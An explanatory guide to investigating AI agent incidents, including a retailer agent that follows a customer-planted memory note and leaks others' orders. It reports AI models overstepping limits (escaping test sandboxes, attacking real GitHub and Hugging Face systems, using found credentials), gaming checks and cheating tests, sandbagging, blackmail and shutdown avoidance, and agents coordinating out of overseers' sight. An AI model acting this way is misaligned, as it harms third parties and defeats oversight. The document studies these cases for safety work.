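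The retailer's investigators first describe the harm from the delivery agent's leak without stating a cause. They write that the agent sent 38 emails containing other customers' names, addresses and orders between Thursday afternoon and Tuesday morning. If they wrote that an attacker had hijacked the agent, they would be assuming intent before checking for it, and might never look at the retailer's own decisions.

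Investigators then build a timeline and cite a supporting record for each entry. The best records come from systems that the agent cannot change, and an important entry should have two of them. The investigators also check that the clocks agree, because if the email service logs in UTC and the chat software in local time, a reply can seem to come before its question. They correct for this by aligning the logs on an event that appears in both.

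| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks earlier | An engineer gives the agent's database account access to all customers' records | Database permission history |
| Four weeks earlier | The retailer switches on the memory that the two agents share | Deployment record |
| Thursday 14:20 | A customer writes that staff want delivery replies to list recent orders from the same postcode | Chat log |
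| Thursday 14:21 | The agent saves this as note 118 | Edit history of the memory |
| Thursday 15:02 | The agent retrieves the note and requests every recent order in a postcode | Transcript and database log |
| Thursday 15:03 | The agent emails the orders to one customer | Email log |
| Friday 09:30 | After six such emails, a recipient asks why a neighbour's order is listed; the agent apologises and closes the conversation | Email log and transcript |
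| Tuesday 10:00 | Another customer forwards an email to staff | Complaints inbox |
| Tuesday 10:08 | An engineer disables the agent's credentials | Account log |

Next, the investigators look for the last point when the harm could have been prevented. For each email, this was just before sending, when a program could have checked whether the listed orders belonged to the recipient. They also find an earlier chance to intervene. If Friday's question had reached a person, staff could have stopped the agent after six emails instead of 38.

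The investigators then list the conditions that had to hold for the leak to happen, and ask of each what would have happened without it. Trivial conditions pass this test, such as the retailer having customers at all, so the investigators keep only those that somebody could reasonably have changed. The test can also miss conditions that duplicate each other. If the customer had planted two identical notes, deleting either one would not have prevented the leak, so each would look irrelevant when tested alone. Investigators therefore need to test similar conditions together as well as separately.

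### Checking for an ordinary software fault

Faults in an agent's conventional code can look like strange behaviour by the model. These faults are easier to confirm and fix, so it makes sense to look for them first. In the leak, the quickest check is to compare what the agent requested from the database with what came back. If the agent had requested one customer's orders and received twelve customers' orders, the fault would be in the database code. The log shows that it requested the orders for a whole postcode and received exactly those orders.

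Investigators should also check whether anyone deployed a change shortly before the first bad output, whether the complete prompt reached the model, and whether the fault follows a particular server, region or product version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which these distinctions mattered. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough for an investigation, which found three separate infrastructure bugs:

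| | Wrong servers | Corrupted text | Lost words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 |
| What users saw | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Faults that came and went, even with the same prompt |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |
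| Where | Mainly Anthropic's own service; rarely on Amazon's and Google's | Anthropic's own service only | Anthropic's own service only |
| Cause | Routing to servers set up for much longer inputs | Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Faulty shortcut for finding the likeliest next words |
| First fix | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |

The complaints contradicted each other because the bugs overlapped. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had constant trouble while others had none.

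Investigators could separate the bugs because each had its own combination of symptoms, models, platforms and dates. The routing bug could not explain the foreign characters, for example, because it had existed for almost three weeks before they appeared. Investigators could then test a change's role by undoing it. Anthropic rolled back the faulty shortcut for Haiku 3.5, noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and rolled it back there too on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the shortcut anyway.

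Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the bug affected a small share of requests. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, the model normally passes 80% of them, and the routing bug affects four. If the model passes two of those four, the bug lowers the score by at most 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by almost two. Anthropic also limits engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which protects privacy but kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change because the change was routine. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

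The case also shows why a timeline needs more than one source. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice, reported on September 12 that every issue had been mitigated and that the company saw none continuing. According to the postmortem, the routing fix was fully deployed on Anthropic's own platform by September 16 and on Amazon's by September 18. An investigator who relied on the notice could have dated the end of the incident several days too early.

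### Why one root cause is rarely enough

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely next word when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of numerical precision. They corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Their explanation was correct but incomplete. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in the shortcut, which began to affect users once the workaround was gone.

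Safety engineers prefer the term "contributing factors" because most accidents require several conditions at once. A list of factors offers several places to intervene, and it remains useful if one of them turns out to be wrong. It also discourages investigators from ending their analysis at the last person or system to act. But a long list can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has to change anything. Each factor therefore needs an estimate of how much harm removing it would have prevented, and the name of someone who can remove it.

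"Five whys", a technique associated with Toyota, can hide this variety. Investigators ask why an event happened, then why that cause arose, and continue for about five rounds. If they start by asking why the email contained strangers' orders, they find that the agent followed a note. It did so because models cannot reliably tell instructions from information, a problem the retailer cannot fix. If they start by asking why the agent could read strangers' orders, they find that an engineer widened its access to meet a launch date. Both chains are correct, but following one does not lead to the other. The technique works better if each question can have several answers, so that the chain becomes a tree.

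### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues provide a checklist of branches for such a tree. They adapted it from methods for studying human error, including a scheme that aviation investigators use to trace accidents from unsafe acts up to supervision and organisational decisions.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

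Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the system and include the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a support agent might give generic advice because a rate limit kept it from looking up the customer's order history.

Cognitive errors are visible failures in one of four functions: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. A coding agent that overlooks an existing part of a program fails at observation. One that has read about monthly subscriptions but writes no code for recurring charges fails at understanding. These errors are the last step before the harm, but Ezell and colleagues attribute them to system and contextual factors. They also stress that the labels describe an agent's outputs and do not imply a human-like mind.

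Applied to the leak, the framework gives this analysis:

| Condition | Type of factor | What would have happened without it | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's message posed as staff policy | Contextual: information | These 38 emails would not have gone out | Chat log; test in the closed copy |
| The software let the agent save customers' text as standing notes | System: scaffolding | At worst, a leak in one conversation | Edit history of the memory |
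| The system prompt did not state whose instructions count | System: system prompt | Unknown; perhaps fewer leaks | Needs an experiment |
| The agent treated the note as genuine | Cognitive: understanding | No leak from this note | Transcripts |
| The agent's account could read every customer's records | Contextual: tools | No leak, whatever the model wrote | Permission history |
| Nothing compared an email's contents with its recipient | System: scaffolding | No email with strangers' orders | Email settings |
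| The agent handled Friday's question itself | Cognitive: action execution | 32 fewer emails | Email log |

The agent's misunderstanding is the most striking factor, but the retailer has little control over it because the provider owns the weights. The database permission is much easier to change, and changing it would have stopped the leak even if the model had made the same mistake. Only experiments on the model can settle whether the provider's training made it too likely to follow such notes.

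Some factors fit more than one type. The memory feature is part of the software, but its contents that week were context. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever type points to a useful correction. A more serious limitation is that none of the three types covers decisions by managers. The engineer widened the agent's access under pressure from a launch date, but the table records only the resulting permission. Investigators should add a row for the organisational decision behind each factor, as the aviation scheme does, because pressure from another launch date may lead an engineer to grant the same permission again.

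### Searching for earlier occurrences

Once investigators understand an incident, they should find out whether similar ones have happened before. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face. Staff started on Thursday, July 23, and suspended all cybersecurity evaluations that day, when they saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday they notified Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, and began contacting the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered.

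Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. This was a good criterion because searching for break-ins would have been almost useless, since every run was a hacking exercise that asked for them. Waiting for complaints would not have worked either, because the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

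Several conditions together contributed to the incident. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its prompt that they were not. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret it had to find. In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran.

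Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company has an interest in that reading, and details in its own account complicate it. In all four runs that hit the most seriously affected organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. In these runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Both explanations fit the framework of Ezell and colleagues, in which the false statement about internet access is a contextual factor and continuing after recognising a real target is an error in decision-making.

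A search for other cases should look for the condition that made the harm possible, starting from the date when that condition first held. Investigators should confirm that the search finds the cases they already know about, read a random sample of what it did not flag, and list which records it covered and which no longer exist. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its scan had missed, which shows why this list is important.

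The retailer searches six weeks of sent email for orders that do not belong to the recipient. It finds the 38 known emails and two more, which the agent sent three weeks before note 118 existed. Both answered customers who had asked about a neighbour's parcel. A leak could therefore happen without the note, but not without the broad database access. The test in the closed copy had not ruled this out, since finding no leaks in 20 conversations without the note is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The investigators correct the number of emails to 40 and tell the legal staff, because two more people may complain and another notification may be needed.

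### What automated analysis can do

Reading transcripts closely is slow, and researchers have been testing whether models can do part of it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

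Zhang and colleagues then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and other models. GPT-4o named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it was shown the whole transcript at once. It found the exact step most often when it judged one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step fell almost to zero with every method.

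Results in 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With GLM-5.2, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%. Newer models also do better without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with direct prompts. On the longer, hand-built part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for the exact step, 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 transcripts, in which case one transcript changes a score by almost four points.

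Deng and colleagues report even higher figures on 300 text transcripts from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro: 80.3% for the exact step, and 85.4% for the agent in the 89 runs where they scored it. These figures may be inflated. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers produced its 12,326 failures by inserting one error into each of many successful runs. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the insertion leaves traces. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading the reasoning at each step in isolation, so it could not have been diagnosing the failures. The 300 transcripts come from eight agent systems, including those two, so the traces may have inflated only part of the score.

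Accuracy drops again when failures are natural and runs are long. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) contains 1,140 such failures, averaging 156 steps. Its best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step where the run went wrong in 24.1% of them, though a stronger model might do better. The failures were labelled by 22 graduate students in computer science, and when two of them marked the same transcript, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators agreed more on shorter runs than on long coding tasks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 and 0.67 respectively (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). If careful readers disagree about where a long run went wrong, the failure may not have a single decisive step.

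The benchmarks are also narrower than an incident investigation, because they only test whether a tool can find one step in one transcript. In each of the retailer's 38 leaking runs, a perfect tool could point to the moment when the agent followed the note, but the agent had saved that note in a different run, and the database permission appears in no transcript. Such tools are more useful for suggesting which steps a person should read first and for finding patterns across many failures. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, all three of the original methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about individual cases.

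## Finding out why the model behaved as it did

Once investigators find the step where a run went wrong, they still need to learn why the model took it, because the right repair depends on the reason. For example, the coding agent that logged in to another team's server used a colleague's password it had found in an old file. If the agent mistook the account for a shared one, a clearer label might prevent the next login. If training taught the model to use any access that helps it finish, a label will do little, and the model may be doing similar things in other projects.

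### Seven explanations for one login

Investigators should write down the possible explanations before testing any of them, along with what each one predicts.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | The agent took the other server to be part of its task | If staff ask the model in a fresh session where the task ends, it gives the wrong limit; clearer wording stops the logins |
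| Belief that it had permission | It took the password for a shared one | Logins stop when the file states whose password it is; the agent hides nothing |
| Belief that it was a test | It took the server for part of an exercise | Logins become rarer when the setting is plainly real |
| Conflicting instructions | "Finish the job" clashed with "stay on this machine" | One sentence ranking the two instructions stops the logins |
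| Injected text | The old file contained an instruction to log in | Logins stop without that text and start in other tasks that contain it |
| Learned habit of seeking reward | Training rewarded finished jobs, however the model finished them | Shortcuts in unrelated tasks, especially hard ones; fewer in checkpoints from before that training |
| Goal at odds with the developer's | The access served some purpose other than the job | Logins that do not help with the job; attempts to hide them; more logins when nobody seems to be watching |

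Words such as "belief" and "goal" are shorthand. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It classes a bad action as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. Investigators should also check whether a user simply asked for the login. Anthropic calls that harmful compliance, as distinct from a model acting on its own motivation against a user's instructions.

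More than one explanation could be true, and a test helps choose between them only if they lead to different results. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes two software agents, one of which follows the other. If both always step the same way, an observer can identify the leader only by intervening, for example by forcing one agent to step left and seeing whether the other copies it. For the coding agent, investigators could add a line to the file stating that the password is private. If the agent would then log in on 5% of runs under a mistaken belief that it had permission, but on 60% under a habit of seeking reward, a single login would favour the habit by twelve to one. Rerunning the original case would not separate the two explanations, because the agent would be expected to log in under either.

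### How many replays are enough

A replay runs the same model version again with the saved prompt, files and tools. The post says this requires at least the full message history and a snapshot of the file system. If the agent used a live website or service that may now respond differently, the post suggests having a language model imitate its responses. The replay then only approximates the original run.

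Because models choose their words partly at random, investigators have to decide how many replays to run. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of runs. One replay misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent replays all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a fault that occurs once in 200 runs, *p* is 0.005. With 100 replays the chance is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, so a team that stopped there would miss a real fault more often than not. For a 95% chance, the probability of missing it every time has to fall to 0.05. Setting 0.995^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

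*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6,

so the team needs 598 replays.

| Fault occurs once in | Chance of seeing it in 10 replays | Chance in 100 replays | Replays for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 100 runs | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 200 runs | 5% | 39% | 598 |
| 1,000 runs | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of reproducing a fault at least once, engineers need about three times as many replays as the average number of runs per fault. A fault that occurs once in 200 runs needs 598 replays. This assumes that every replay has the same chance of failing. Anthropic's routing bug in 2025 would have broken that assumption, because 598 replays that all reached healthy servers would not have reproduced the fault.

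Reproducing the fault shows only that it can recur. Finding its cause requires comparing conditions, which takes far more runs. Suppose a fault occurs once in 200 runs with the original label, and a clearer label halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, investigators would need roughly 9,400 runs with each label.

### Starting from the decision point

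Investigators can avoid most of those runs by resampling. They keep the transcript up to a chosen step, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often the harmful action follows. If the coding agent logs in after 2% of continuations from step 8 but 40% of those from step 9, something that entered the transcript between those two points made the login much more likely. If the rate rises only once, investigators can locate the rise in a 20-step run by testing about five starting points, because each test halves the remaining range. Starting where the rate is already 40%, they could use about 80 runs per condition, instead of 9,400, to detect a change that halves it.

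The new material that affected the model's behavior at step 9 could be the password file or a sentence of the model's own reasoning. Investigators have to replace each separately to find out which.

Anthropic used this method after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, during a security test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays under similar conditions, so the situation alone cannot explain the attack. The 83% does not measure how often Mythos 5 would reach that point. The comparison may also be a little unfair if the other models were continuing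 a transcript that Mythos 5 had begun, since they might never have written the steps that led there.

### Changing one element at a time

Investigators next edit one part of the context and count again how often the behavior occurs. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed these concerns in the email in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the review with a harmless one, the model never did so, so the surveillance material was the trigger.

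They then removed the possible reasons one by one. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, while removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about ten percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once they had removed the stronger influences.

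Disclosure also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed the concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If ethics alone had driven disclosure, these rates would probably have been closer. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also influenced the model.

The Alignment Forum post describes three ways such tests can mislead. Causes can interact, as the change of country did. An edit can leave behind some of what it was meant to remove. It can also change something else. For example, deleting the password file might also remove the only mention of the other server, so fewer logins would not prove that the password was the cause.

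Adding a sentence to a prompt can be as informative as removing one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked seven models to write a program to a specification and told them the work would be accepted when all tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated, in 88% of the relevant runs overall. With an added sentence saying which instruction came first, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. The unresolved conflict was therefore necessary for the cheating. But two Claude models followed the specification without the extra sentence, so training presumably affected how each model resolved the conflict. A developer who fixed only the wording would leave the other models prone to cheat when instructions conflict in ways nobody has noticed.

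A test can also provide evidence against an innocent explanation. After the GitHub attack, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the evaluation. Kumari reports that the model often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm and then continued. If the model had acted only because it sincerely believed it was in an evaluation, the warnings should have stopped it.

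### The case for model forensics

The Alignment Forum post uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a concerning action. It mainly argues that a bad act does not by itself establish misalignment. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. But if it was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

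The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have less alarming explanations. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow the shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% of runs to 18% when researchers removed a line that told it to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

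The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Its compilers chose the cases to make this point, so it does not measure how often a closer look clears a model. Some of the explanations are not very reassuring either. According to the post's summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. That rules out a hidden plot, but such a drive could do a lot of damage in a payment system.

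*Model Incrimination*, a paper in the same line of research, sets out a protocol that starts with generating hypotheses and tests it in six environments where models do something concerning. In one of them, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for coding errors to a software library and then save its work. The library already had many errors, so the check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix all the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead. Its reasoning contained remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

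The researchers first tested whether the model used workarounds out of laziness or because of a misunderstanding. If it was lazy, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as they removed errors. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have advised someone else to leave the errors alone, and it never did.

The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew the developer would object. In one test, the model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and a narrow option hid the workaround. It chose that option no more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

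Even careful tests leave room for dispute, because an explanation that fits one set of edits can fail on the next. Aditya and Gerson attributed deliberate underperformance by the models DeepSeek R1 and o3 almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A reader commenting on a copy of *Why did my model do that?* on the website LessWrong strongly disagreed about o3 and pointed to a study with more detailed tests, including whether o3's behaviour changed with the stated consequences.

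The method also depends on conditions that many organisations do not meet. Somebody has to monitor the agent, false alarms have to be rare because each investigation takes a lot of work, and staff have to have saved enough data to replay the run. A more capable misaligned model would probably act where it had a plausible excuse, so its misalignment would be the hardest to identify.

### Tracing the behaviour to training

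A company that rents its model can run most of the experiments described so far, but usually only the developer can run the next ones. The developer first runs the same case on checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. If the coding agent logs in on 40% of continuations with the released model and 3% with the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning probably contributed. The developer then searches the transcripts from that stage for similar shortcuts and checks what score each received. A shortcut that earned high scores thousands of times is a better explanation than one that appears once.

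Researchers can test the explanation by retraining without the suspect data. *Probe-based data attribution*, from the research company Goodfire, does this with OLMo 2, an open family of models with published intermediate checkpoints. A harmful behaviour emerged during a training stage that taught the model to prefer one of two answers. Goodfire ranked the training examples by their suspected influence on the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped which of their answers was marked as better, and repeated the stage from the checkpoint before it. It also repeated the stage with the original data to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of training again.

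OpenAI traced the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update to reward signals. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began returning users to the previous version three days later. According to its account that May, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

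Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it, but the release tests included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later said that decision was wrong.

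OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account does not describe retraining the model with individual changes removed. Because the three changes may have acted together, a full test would need a separate training run for each of their eight possible combinations, from none to all.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, can support an explanation of its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to compare a model with its version before the last round of training. One takes the difference between the two sets of weights and keeps only its strongest component, which can isolate a planted behaviour. The other needs only the models' outputs and exaggerates the differences in how likely each model is to choose particular words. Behaviour that arose by accident may be harder to isolate than behaviour planted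 by researchers.

Internal evidence is also open to interpretation. The post cites the possibility that one circuit in a model drives an action while another represents the action as wrong. A detector might then find signs of disapproval in a model that takes the action anyway. Before relying on such a tool, investigators should know how often it detects real faults and how often it reports false ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and do not disclose it when asked.

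### Written reasoning as evidence

Chain of thought is the best place to look for hypotheses. Investigators would not have thought to test the coding agent for a false belief about shared accounts without some sign of one in its reasoning or elsewhere in the record. But reasoning that reads like an explanation may not be what caused the action.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably did not rely on the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most of them larger models gave less faithful reasoning.

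Those models are now old, and models trained to reason at length seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, though the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary use, without prompts designed to provoke it, and that reasoning models are more faithful but not entirely so.

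A model's written reasons can also be real but incomplete. In the investor email experiment, Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons at once for disclosing the surveillance. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so counting the stated reasons would have given the wrong ranking.

A model's reasoning is stronger evidence of what information it had than of what caused it to act. The Decoder's *Claude models reached out of test environments and attacked real-world systems* describes how Mythos 5 concluded that publishing a malicious package would be "NOT okay", then returned to thinking that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. The first conclusion is good evidence that the model had recognised the problem. Counterfactual tests are needed to determine whether the second caused the upload or merely excused it.

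Asking the model afterwards is weaker still, because the copy that answers did not take the action. After an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine in January 2026, Anthropic questioned the model about it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that belonged to the exercise the other 21%. It never said that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party, so the interview alone would not have shown that the model had considered this possibility in 1% of its blocks of reasoning during the original run.

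An agent's reasoning can also sway the models that analyse its transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis in METR's investigation at OpenAI "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An analyst can help guard against this by reading only the actions and tool results at first, and writing down an explanation before reading the reasoning.

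### What outside investigators would need

The developer holds the evidence about a model's training and has a stake in what an investigation finds. On July 28, 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

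According to The Decoder's summary, the proposal's first group of questions is about the behaviour itself. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether an agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group is about the cause: whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned measures would address what produced it.

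To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also asks for complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data with automated classifiers, which could show how often similar incidents happened in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data. It acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

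Developers have reasons to limit such access. Their weights and training methods are valuable, and an outside investigator can lose a credential, as METR did in March. On-site access reduces that risk, but the developer still has a stake in what the investigators find.

Developers still set the terms of outside investigations. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Goodfire and two other research groups, Apollo Research and Transluce. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for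 technical, security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come from the companies' own announcements.

The choice of interviewees matters because transcripts and training data can show, for example, that a model learned to flatter users, but not that testers objected before the release.

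## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitoring tools, responders on call and detailed logs, and could have stopped the test at any time, but it learned of the attack only a week after the attack had ended. Both companies published long accounts, and outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts, so outsiders can follow the response almost hour by hour.

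The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got out of their closed environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server from which the test machines installed software.

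### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to May 12, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents could post there because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server. By May 26, some agents were using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at around that time, but OpenAI describes no response.

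The second warning came on June 27, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package server. A security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

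On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down. The next day, responders found an administrator account and plug-ins that no employee had created, and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than six hours after they opened the incident. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

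The repair was quick but dealt only with the server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the first new runs to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. The repair held for about three hours of testing, until an agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8. The rebuilt server no longer held the old messages, but the research model had been in training while the message board and the internet were available, and rebuilding the server could not remove a habit already in the model's weights. On July 8, the model's agents found a different way to post messages.

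OpenAI also lost information between incidents. The responders on June 27 had described the message board, but on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. A rule that reopened earlier alerts from the same test might have shown them the June finding before they approved the restart.

### Nine days from break-in to discovery

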